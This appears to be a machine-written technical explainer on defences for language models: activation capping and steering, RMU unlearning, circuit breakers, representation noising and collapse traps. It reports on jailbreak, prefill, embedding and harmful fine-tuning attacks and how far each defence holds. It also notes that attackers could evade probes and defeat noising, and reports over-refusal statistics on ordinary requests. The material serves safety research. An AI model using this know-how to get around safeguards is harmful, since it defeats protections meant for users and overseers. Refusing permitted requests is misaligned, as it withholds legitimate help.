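A floor moves a token only as far as needed to bring its component along a direction up to a threshold. The table shows how far different operations move three tokens whose components along the unit vector v are 11, 7.9 and 3. The threshold is 8, so the first token is ordinary, the second is just below the threshold, and the third has drifted far below it.

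| Operation | Token at 11 | Token at 7.9 | Token at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to a floor of 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Reflect across 8 if below it | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Move to 12 if below 8 | 0 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Add 5 to every token | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Projection | 11 | 7.9 | 3 |

Adding 5 to every token corrects the drifted one, but it also pushes the ordinary one to 16, which may be outside the range that later layers normally receive. Projection moves the ordinary token furthest, and if the direction is desirable, it removes the trait the developer wants to keep.

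Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared three of these approaches. They told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by changing activations. One method adds the same vector to every token. The other two act only on tokens below a threshold m, moving them either to a fixed target or towards their mirror image on the other side of m. For a token with component ρ, the mirror method makes this change:

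h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m

With α = ½, it is exactly the floor that capping uses.

In Llama, all three methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion, with coherence scores of about 87 to 95 out of 100. Adding a vector to every token lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, even at its best settings. Mirroring preserved capability best. Adding a vector to every token also made the model repeat itself most in longer conversations, and the model's coherence declined over the ten-turn conversations about emotional support.

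Moving tokens to a fixed target preserved ability in every case except honesty in Llama. There, tokens from neutral prompts fell near or below the threshold, so the method moved ordinary text as if it were dishonest. Judging by the table above, mirroring did better because it barely moves a token just below the threshold, while the fixed-target method moves it all the way to the target. Capping also barely moves a token just below its floor. This matters because the floor is close to the average ordinary response, so many ordinary tokens must fall below it, though most should need only a small correction.

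### How far can one trust the absence of measured loss?

The researchers chose the capping setting by varying the position and number of capped layers and the percentile, then measuring harm and ability for each combination and reporting the best. Because they tried many settings and the scores are noisy, the best one will tend to look better than it would on fresh questions. Running the same experiments with different software lowered scores by 2% to 3%, so small losses or gains are hard to interpret. The researchers also replayed four conversations with the chosen setting. In one, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened the model, while the capped version responded more cautiously. These cases are encouraging, but they don't test whether capping damages other abilities.

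Choosing a setting because it passes particular benchmarks can also damage abilities those benchmarks don't test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selected steering settings that lowered scores on a protected set of tests by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj tested four models and seven behaviours, using added vectors instead of caps. Settings within these limits could still degrade abilities outside the protected set, and their effects carried over unevenly to free-form writing.

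Such damage is likely in languages other than English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated the Assistant Axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, then compared the model's average ordinary response in each language with the floor set from English. The average was above the floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would raise ordinary responses along the axis, generally most in languages with the least text on the web.

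The correction would also point partly in the wrong direction. The cosine between the English axis and another language's own axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Raising a Swahili response by 5 along the English axis would raise it by only about 1.9 along the Swahili axis, with the rest of the movement at right angles to that axis. Yoo and colleagues did not test the cap, so its effect on ability in these languages is unknown. It could even help, since low-resource languages are often easier to jailbreak. But the main argument for capping is that it leaves ordinary values unchanged, and an English floor does not do this in Swahili. A developer would at least need to calibrate the floor separately for each language.

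### Pushing a deception direction too far

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured how the side effects grow as steering gets stronger. The experiments used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and directions that separate deceptive from honest answers. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others gave it an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, such as one in which it compiled safety reports for a factory that would face heavy fines if an injury were disclosed.

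Luikham subtracted a multiple of a direction from every token in layers 19 to 32. This is additive steering, not clamping, so the final value still varies between tokens. But like a strongly negative clamp, it can push activations well below zero. The table shows the results for one fabrication direction. A judge model scored fabrication from 0 to 100, and the random controls used directions of the same length at the same layers.

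| Coefficient | Fabrication without instruction | Fabrication when instructed | WikiText perplexity | Perplexity, six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 91.0 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 66.5 | 5.23 | 4.86–4.90 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.28 | 5.12–5.21 |
| −1.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 13.85 | 5.67–5.85 |

At the largest coefficient, −1.5, perplexity nearly tripled, while random directions raised it by about a fifth, so the size of the intervention explains only a small part of the increase. Going from −1 to −1.5 almost doubled perplexity and made the model almost no more honest. The right strength also depended on the prompt. A coefficient of −0.5 was enough for lies the model told without instruction, but it barely reduced lies the model was instructed to tell.

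Random directions are also a useful check on the benefit. Luikham regenerated the few uninstructed answers that the judge had rated as fabricated, using a coefficient of −1. Subtracting the fabrication direction made 97% of them honest, while subtracting a random direction made 35% honest on average.

The judge's coherence scores did not reflect the damage measured by perplexity. For fabrication without instruction, average coherence stayed at 100 at every strength in the table. One reason may be that the model could still write short answers well while predicting Wikipedia text badly. The judge also gave higher scores than a human rater did. Among answers the judge scored below 90 for coherence, its average was 50 and the human's was 24.

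Steering too strongly can make a model look more deceptive. Luikham calculated another direction from uninstructed answers that left out important facts. Subtracting it lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 37.4 at the smallest coefficient, but the score rose to 75.4 at the largest, where coherence had fallen to 56 and perplexity exceeded 1,300. Garbled answers also leave out important facts, so the judge may have counted some of this incoherence as deception.

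Subtraction causes this damage partly because it moves every token, including those in Wikipedia articles that have nothing to do with lying. A ceiling along the same direction, which Luikham did not try, would change only tokens whose activations exceed it, and might keep most of the honesty at a much lower perplexity. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead allows the push and limits the incoherence directly. Its cap pulls an activation back when the cosine between it and a direction associated with coherent English falls below a floor. A strong push at right angles to that direction leaves the component along it unchanged but lengthens the whole vector, which lowers the cosine. This cap can therefore catch a disturbance that a floor on the component alone would miss.

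## What happens when training pushes harmful representations towards a random, orthogonal or noisy target?

A developer can train a model to produce different activations on harmful text, rather than changing the activations at run time. Three methods for this appeared in 2024. One pushes harmful activations towards a fixed random vector, another towards any vector at right angles to the original, and the third towards Gaussian noise. All three reduced the harm their developers measured, usually while lowering general benchmark scores by no more than about two points. But the trained models often produce nonsense where a refusal would be better, results vary a lot between models, and training does not work at all with some targets.

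### One fixed random vector

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, together with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. Before training, the developer draws one random vector u, with every entry between 0 and 1, and scales it to length one. Training then minimises:

‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

This is the two-term loss given earlier, with c·u as the target and α as the weight on the second term, the retain loss. The number c sets the target's length. Training should move the representation of every harmful token to the same point, c·u, regardless of the token's content.

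Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied this to Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. At that weight, moving an ordinary activation by 1 adds as much to the loss as missing the target by about 35, so training strongly favours keeping activations on ordinary text unchanged. They trained only three layers, for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

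| Method on Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. It removed less of the hazardous knowledge than RMU did, and it lowered general knowledge scores by 17 points, compared with 1.3 for RMU.

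### Why the answers turn into nonsense

Dang and colleagues explain the effect on the model's answers by assuming that training has succeeded. The activation on a harmful token is then c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for all the later layers and W for the matrix that turns their output into logits. For a small error:

logits = W·g(c·u + ε) ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

J is the matrix of derivatives of g at c·u. The term W·g(c·u) is the same for every harmful prompt, and the other term is random. Neither term contains information about the question, so the model can only guess or produce gibberish. RMU in effect deliberately spoofs the later layers by giving them a vector unrelated to the text.

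Dang and colleagues also argue that the model becomes less confident. They had it generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the largest logit at each step. After RMU, these values were lower and formed a narrower, roughly bell-shaped distribution. This fits with the logits having become random, but it is weaker evidence of low confidence. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the largest logit can fall without the model becoming less confident. The derivation also doesn't rule out a model that confidently repeats one wrong token.

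The same reasoning suggests why RMU resists gradient-based jailbreak searches. If the activation stays near c·u whatever the prompt, changing a word in the prompt barely changes the output, so the attacker learns little from the gradient.

### How long should the target be?

A longer target removed more hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU further. The right length depends on the layer. With the target length c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and had little effect in layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, harmful activations were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the loss did not converge.

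Dang and colleagues report this pattern without fully explaining it. A likely reason is that the required change is easier to learn when it is nearly the same for every token. To move an activation h to a target t, the trained layers have to add t − h to the residual stream. If t is much longer than h, then t − h is almost the same vector for every token. If t is shorter, t − h is mostly −h, so the layers must learn to cancel a different vector for each token. For example, if the target has length 6.5 and h is at right angles to it, the required change has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the target when h has length 2, but only 0.21 when h has length 30.

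A long target also weakens whatever remains of the original signal, because these models normalise the residual stream before every attention and MLP step and before the final prediction. Suppose a signal of length 3 remains, and training adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The stream is now about ten times as long, so after normalisation the signal has about a tenth of its usual strength.

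Adaptive RMU sets the target's length from the original activation:

t = β‖h_old(x_f)‖·u

Dang and colleagues report using β = 5, which makes each target five times as long as the activation, so an activation of length 4 gets a target of length 20 and one of length 30 gets 150. Compared with RMU, this lowered WMDP biology accuracy by a further 13.1% on average in the early layers and 15.6% in the later ones. A developer still has to choose β by trial but no longer needs to search for a new c at every layer.

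These settings don't carry over reliably to other models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested both methods on four models, using a score that multiplies success at forgetting by above-chance accuracy on MMLU. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40 but left Llama-3.1-8B's unchanged at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B's at 0.30. Adaptive RMU scored 0.00 on Mistral-7B, almost certainly because MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance.

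### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaced the random vector with a condition on the angle between the new activation and the old one. Their main method, representation rerouting, uses this loss on harmful text:

max(0, cos(h_old(x_f), h_new(x_f)))

The cosine is 1 before training and 0 when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Going past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. If the old activation is (3, 4), then (4, −3) and (40, −30) both give a loss of zero, because the cosine ignores length, so there is no need to choose c. The condition is also easier to meet than a fixed target, which specifies every entry of the vector (4,096 in Llama-3-8B), while a right angle is one equation.

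The retain loss is the distance ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖, this time not squared. The weights on the two losses change over the T steps of training:

weight on harmful text = a(1 − t/2T)

weight on retain text = a·t/2T

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a was 10 and T was 150, so training began with a weight of 10 on disruption and none on retention, and ended with 5 on each. The researchers applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) in layers 0 to 20. The process took 20 minutes on one GPU.

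The choice of training text also mattered. Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests, so an ordinary harmful prompt may never produce the activations the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples, leaving only the harmful reply. Without these examples, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 was 5.8% instead of 2.5%. The retain set contained ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. Leaving out the refusals lowered attack success to 0.6% but also reduced the model's abilities.

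When the trained model was given the beginning of a harmful reply, the cosine similarity between its activations and the original model's dropped sharply from layer 10 onwards, before it had generated any text of its own. When the key word was disguised with hyphens, the change came later, and the model began to write before switching to meaningless text.

The activations also often grew much larger in norm, although nothing in the loss requires this. Zou and colleagues don't say why, but one possible reason is that a layer can bring the cosine close to zero by adding a very large vector, without cancelling the original activation. Adding a vector k times as long as the original activation h, at right angles to it, gives a cosine with h of 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.10 for k = 10. If this is the reason, circuit breakers partly end up doing what RMU is designed to do. The growth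 was uneven, though. For one prompt, it was clear at layer 20 but slight at layer 10.

Zou and colleagues suggest using these changes to detect when the circuit breaker has activated. The system could then stop generating text and tell the user that the request looks harmful, rather than leave them with gibberish.

### What circuit breakers cost

MT-Bench uses a judge model to score conversations out of 10, and Open LLM averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Attack success below is averaged over nine kinds of attack and the same harmful requests with no attack.

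| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1% |
| With circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7% |
| With circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8% |
| With adversarial training | 6.00 | 61.2 | 31.7% |

The largest loss was on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Llama-3 lost 1.8 points and Mistral lost 2.2. Mathematics scores hardly changed for Llama-3 and rose slightly for Mistral.

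The gains were largest against attacks that get around the model's refusal. When an attacker wrote the first words of a compliant answer, Llama-3's rate of harmful answers fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. When the attacker changed the model's activations directly to make it less likely to refuse, the rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. In a model that reads images, harmful compliance under specially altered images fell from 91.0% to 14.3%, with little change on two tests of image understanding. In tests of harmful actions through software tools, forcing the model to begin with the action succeeded 82% of the time before training and 14% after, and accuracy on ordinary tool use did not drop.

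These are good results, but the attack success rate counts a meaningless answer as a success for the defence. The tests of ability contain mostly ordinary requests, so they show little about how the model handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that attackers later had more success against defences that train models to forget.

Zou and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the same data to read the activations without changing them, and stopped the answer as soon as a classifier flagged a token. On five of the test settings, the average attack success rate for Llama-3 was 6.8% with the better classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. For Mistral, the rates were 14.3% and 11.2%. The classifier came fairly close to circuit breakers, although its test was easier because the attackers did not know about it. It also leaves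 the model's activations unchanged on every request it does not flag.

### Which targets failed to train?

Zou and colleagues compared four losses for harmful text, this time averaging over six attack settings. A dash means that training did not converge.

| Target on harmful text | Llama-3: attack success | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random unit vector (RMU loss) | – | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
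| New zero-centred random vector at each step | – | – | Not reported | Not reported |
| New positive random vector at each step | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | Not reported |
| Right angle to the original | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |

The cosine loss was the most stable of the four and clearly the best in Llama-3. The choice is less obvious in Mistral, where the fixed random vector blocked more attacks than the cosine loss but left the MT-Bench score 0.4 points lower. The paper reports that random targets in general lowered both attack success and ability in Mistral.

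It is odd at first sight that new positive vectors worked and new zero-centred ones did not. Zou and colleagues offer no explanation, but averaging over the random targets gives a plausible one. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the activation h to a new target t at each step. If the average target is m, then:

average of ‖h − t‖² = ‖h − m‖² + a constant

Training on changing targets is therefore equivalent, on average, to training on their mean, m. For zero-centred vectors m is zero, so training pulls harmful activations towards zero. For positive vectors m is not zero. If their entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each vector is scaled to length one, m has a length of about 0.87 and all its entries are equal. Any two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, so a new positive target is never very far from the last one.

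The result changes if the activation is scaled to length one before measuring the distance. The squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(h, t). With zero-centred targets, the cosine averages zero, so the average loss is 2 wherever h points and the training steps cancel out. Positive targets still push h in a consistent direction.

The paper describes both kinds of distance. Its appendix calls the random targets unit vectors but does not state whether the activations were scaled too. The results suggest that they were scaled for the changing targets. Positive vectors that change at every step average out to a fixed target, so it would be strange for them to train well in Llama-3 while a truly fixed vector failed under the same loss. The difference is easier to explain if the RMU loss used unscaled activations, as RMU normally does. A poorly chosen target length could then have stopped it from converging,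 especially at layer 20, and the paper reports that this loss needs extensive tuning.

A later experiment supports the averaging argument. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set the target to the original activation plus a vector in a random direction. With one vector fixed in advance, Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, and the cosine similarity between the new and original activations was only 0.11. With a new vector at each step, the average target is the original activation, so training should change almost nothing. Accuracy was still 53.1% in that case, and the cosine similarity was 0.98.

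### Matching harmful activations to noise

Representation noising has a different purpose. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted to protect a model whose weights an attacker already has. The attacker can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and the defender cannot intervene. The idea is to remove the information in harmful activations beforehand, so that the attacker has less to recover. The loss has three parts:

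loss on harmless text + α × distance from noise − β × loss on harmful text

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on harmless text, which serves as a retain loss. Unlike the retain losses of RMU and circuit breakers, it lets activations on harmless text change as long as the predictions remain good. The middle term pushes the distribution of harmful activations towards Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. It estimates the gap between the two distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise samples. The last term is gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting harmful text.

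This noise is centred on zero, like the targets that failed for Zou and colleagues, but the loss is different. Squared distance to a new random vector is smallest, on average, at the centre of the noise. A loss that compares distributions is smallest when the activations have the same centre and spread as the noise. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all samples of this noise have a length close to 64, so matching it does not mean shrinking the activations to zero.

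The table gives the average harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers.

| Defence | Before | After 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | After 10,000 examples, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Harmless-text loss and gradient ascent | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
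| All three terms | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The noise term accounted for nearly all of the protection under the stronger attack. Scores on seven benchmarks stayed within 0.02 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model could still learn harmless new tasks about as well as before. The defence also depends on changing the early layers, since the protection disappeared when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while installing it.

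In theory, activations that follow the same noise distribution for every input carry no information about the input. Matching the noise over a whole batch is a weaker condition, because the activations could look like noise taken together while each harmful text still had its own recognisable vector. Rosati and colleagues found signs that noising removed only part of this information. A simple classifier became worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, but the two groups were still separable along one of the main directions in the last layer.

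Rosati and colleagues report that the protection depends heavily on the training settings and that attackers can defeat it with higher learning rates or more data. Yi and colleagues found the protection weaker. When they fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples, it became roughly as harmful as an unprotected one after about 400 steps. They trained on the examples for 20 epochs and used LoRA adapters for both the defence and the attack, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

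### Making the whole model fail instead

Yi and colleagues conclude that removing selected knowledge cannot stop this kind of attack, because a capable model can simply learn the harmful task again. Their defence, the collapse trap, makes the model useless if someone tries. It sets no target for any activation. During safety training it minimises:

L_safe(θ) + λ·L_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

Here θ is the model's weights. The expression in brackets gives the weights the model would have after one step of fine-tuning on harmful data. L_collapse is low when the model predicts one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the context. Training therefore moves the weights to values at which the model behaves normally, but at which a step of harmful fine-tuning would push it towards repeating that word.

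Without a defence, Gemma2-9B gave harmful answers 39.4% of the time on average after fine-tuning on 100 to 500 harmful examples. Representation noising reduced this to 37.2%, and the collapse trap reduced it to 5.2%. With 500 examples, the rates were 65.5% without a defence, 62.6% with noising and 11.3% with the trap. After this kind of fine-tuning, one model with the trap was asked for a list of offensive words and replied with little but the word "error".

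Harmless fine-tuning mostly still worked. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the new task was 0.7 points higher with the trap than without it for classifying sentiment, 0.7 points lower for sorting news and the same for mathematics, although Qwen2-7B lost 3 points in mathematics. Installing the trap also made safety training 2.8 times slower.

The three 2024 methods are designed to limit the damage to harmful text. The collapse trap is designed to damage the model generally, but only if someone fine-tunes it for harm. This may be a sensible trade for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but an honest customer who overlooked some harmful text in a large dataset could end up paying for a damaged model. The researchers found that the model still collapses when harmful examples are mixed into a harmless dataset, though more slowly.

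### Choosing a target for its side effects

To hide harmful knowledge, *Beyond Forgetting* adds a meaningful direction to harmful activations instead of pushing them towards a random target. For example, the direction can be one that separates true statements from false ones. The paper also tests the opposite, training the model to remove the component along a direction. The table shows the effects of both methods on Zephyr-7B, with truthfulness measured by TruthfulQA accuracy.

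| Training target for harmful text | TruthfulQA | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Add a random direction | 38.4 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Add the truthfulness direction | 44.9 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Remove a random direction | 38.6 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Remove the truthfulness direction | 26.1 | 32.9 | 52.0 |

Adding either direction hid the hazardous knowledge about equally well, which suggests that almost any long enough vector would work. The choice of direction mainly affected the model's other behaviour. The truthfulness direction made the model more truthful on questions unrelated to weapons, and a refusal direction made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless instruction it was tested on.

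Random targets can have serious side effects too. In one run with a random target, Mistral-7B became unable to classify film reviews, answering neither "positive" nor "negative" on 93.2% of the positive ones. Its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 51.3%, a noticeable loss but hardly one that suggests such a severe failure. In another run with a random target, the model failed to give a valid answer on only 0.5% of negative reviews. Average benchmark scores from a single run are therefore weak evidence that a random target is safe.

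The same paper also tests changing activations at run time instead of training the model. Adding or removing the truthfulness direction this way changed TruthfulQA scores as expected, but it did not selectively remove hazardous knowledge. WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together, probably because only the trained version had a retain loss to protect ordinary text.

Several other targets appeared in 2025 and 2026:

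- *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant of RMU that adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size to the original activation instead of replacing it.
- *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a vector of +1s and −1s, and moves the activation mainly along the entries that matter most for the forget set.
- Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, edit the weights directly so that the model mistakes one concept for another. In their example, it treats questions about Stephen King as if they were about Donald Trump.

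Redirecting activations to a real concept keeps the text natural, because later layers receive an activation they can use. However, the model then gives fluent false answers, which a user may find harder to spot than gibberish.

Atil and colleagues kept RMU's fixed random vector but replaced both squared distances with cosines, so the length of the target no longer matters. They also adjusted the weight on the retain loss automatically during training. This gave the best combined score for hazardous knowledge on three of their four models, including 0.43 on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B the score was 0.00, so performance on general knowledge had apparently fallen to chance again. They changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell whether the cosine caused either result.

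### Has anyone trained towards zero?

There appears to be no published test that trains whole harmful activations towards the zero vector. The nearest experiments remove only the component along a chosen direction. In *Beyond Forgetting*, the target for doing this is:

t = h_old − c(h_old·v)v

With c = 1, this is the projection described earlier, but c was probably larger in some runs. In one of them, removing a random direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 37.7%. A random direction holds so little of an activation that removing it with c = 1 should have had almost no effect. A large c would reverse the component and magnify it.

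Atil and colleagues ran a cleaner test on toxic text. They trained a classifier at each of nine layers to find a toxicity direction, then penalised the square of the activation's component along it. This penalty is lowest when the component is zero, as is the one Lee and colleagues applied to the sparse features of robot models. Reusing their loss for hazardous knowledge had cut toxicity by only 2% to 3%, but the new penalty cut it by 6% to 24%. Their score combining low toxicity with general knowledge rose from 0.34 to 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 in the other three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty at some late layers rose above 80 during training instead of falling.

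Pushing a whole activation to zero would probably work less well. The trained layers would have to cancel a different vector for every token, which is the same difficulty that RMU seems to have with short targets. Normalisation would also partly undo the shrinking. If training shrinks an activation from (3, 4) to (0.03, 0.04), dividing by its length still gives the next layer almost the same input as before. The harmful information would therefore still reach that layer, although the model might well malfunction because the layer's output would outweigh the shrunken original.

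Training harmful activations towards zero would be easy to test, because setting c to zero in RMU's loss makes the target a zero vector. Dang and colleagues found that RMU removed less hazardous knowledge as c got smaller, which suggests that a zero target would work poorly.

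## How far do the effects spread to other harms and to harmless requests?

A loss with a forget set and a retain set controls activations only on the text in those sets. Developers want the disruption to spread to harms outside the forget set and to leave harmless requests alone, but neither happens completely. Circuit breakers protect best against harms like those in the training data, and they make models refuse a few more ordinary requests. A model trained with RMU can get an anatomy question wrong because one of the answer options names a virus.

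### Does the protection cover new kinds of harm?

Zou and colleagues built their forget set by having a model without safeguards write short harmful requests and replies on many topics. They deleted any example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the benchmark behind the attack success rates given earlier. Memorisation alone therefore can't explain the low rates, but the training and test data cover much the same kinds of harm.

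To test whether protection transfers between kinds of harm, they split the training data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. They then measured attack success in each category, averaged over six attacks. Llama-3 resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. In other categories, protection depended largely on how similar the category was to the training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected the model more widely than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral-7B was less sensitive to a change of category.

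One possible reason is that a narrow training set lets the model rely on the topic. Suppose the activation on a harmful reply has one part that all harmful replies share and another that reflects the topic. If every example is about hacking, the trained layers can lower the loss by responding to the hacking part, which is absent from a reply about poison. If the topics vary, only the shared part is present every time, so the layers have to respond to it. Another possible explanation, which the experiment can't distinguish from the first, is that broad categories overlap with the others, since most cybercrime is also illegal.

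Zou and colleagues also tested transfer between languages by machine-translating the harmful requests into six languages and translating the answers back into English for scoring. Nothing in their description of the training data suggests it included these languages. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Language | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
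|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 50.7 | 6.6 | 26.6 | 3.7 |
| Ukrainian | 50.7 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 31.2 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 6.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Guarani | 14.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 |

Most of the protection carried over to other languages. It was weakest for Thai in Mistral-7B, where circuit breakers cut attack success by 59%, compared with 85% in Mandarin. The Zulu figures are hard to interpret because the original models rarely gave a harmful answer in Zulu, perhaps because they write it badly.

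The good results for images and software tools, described earlier, aren't evidence of this kind of transfer. Zou and colleagues added harmful examples with images to the training data before testing on images, and harmful tool calls before testing on tools. They also limit their conclusions about robustness to single-turn conversations, so transfer to attacks spread over several turns is also untested.

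### How many ordinary requests does it block?

To measure over-refusal, Zou and colleagues took 500 English, non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and searched the models' answers for stock refusal phrases. For models with circuit breakers, they also used perplexity, because these models often respond with nonsense instead of a refusal when they treat a request as harmful.

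| Model | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B with adversarial training | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% |

Adding circuit breakers raised the number of refusals from 10 to 17 in Mistral, which could be partly chance. In Llama-3, refusals nearly tripled, from 11 to 31, which is too large a change to dismiss. Zou and colleagues point out that the rates remain far below that of Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from early 2024, but a developer deciding whether to add circuit breakers to Llama-3 needs the comparison with the original Llama-3.

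The true rate of wrongful refusals could be higher for harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The standard test for such questions is XSTest, but Zou and colleagues had included it in the retain set, so they couldn't use it as a fair test. WildChat is closer to everyday use, and few of its requests are likely to be borderline.

### Would it be enough to detect harm and stop?

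Zou and colleagues tested small classifiers, called probes, as an alternative to circuit breakers. If a probe detects harm, the system stops the answer and sends a refusal. The better probe was a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. It read layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama-3.

A probe can block more attacks just by flagging more text, so the researchers set its threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breakers did. The table shows attack success at that threshold.

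| Test | Mistral-7B, probe | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, probe | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks from an automated pipeline | 26.2% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Text found by gradient search | 14.6% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Altered input embeddings | 13.0% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
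| Average | 14.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 3.6% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Without either defence, the averages were 80.6% for Mistral and 32.6% for Llama-3, so a probe that changes nothing inside the model provided most of the benefit. It did better than circuit breakers on two of Mistral's five tests. With Mistral, the probe let through 12.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 4.9% for circuit breakers. These requests contain no trick, so a better probe might close some of the gap.

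These figures probably overstate how well the probe works, since Zou and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it. An attacker with access to the model's internals could search for text that produces a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score low.

The probe's mistakes are less troublesome, however, because a user whose harmless question triggers it gets a clear refusal. Circuit breakers change the weights for every request, so they could also alter answers that count as neither harmful nor refused. The two methods can also be used together, as Zou and colleagues suggest.

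### One word from the forget set

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* examines a different kind of spread. Dang Huu-Tien and colleagues took models trained to forget the hazardous biology and cybersecurity in WMDP and tested them on ordinary MMLU questions. In each question, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. One question was about the symptoms of facial nerve compression. The correct option was still there, and the virus had nothing to do with the question.

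This change should make the test slightly easier for a normal model, because one of the wrong answers is now absurd. The original Zephyr-7B did improve, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the models trained to forget got much worse.

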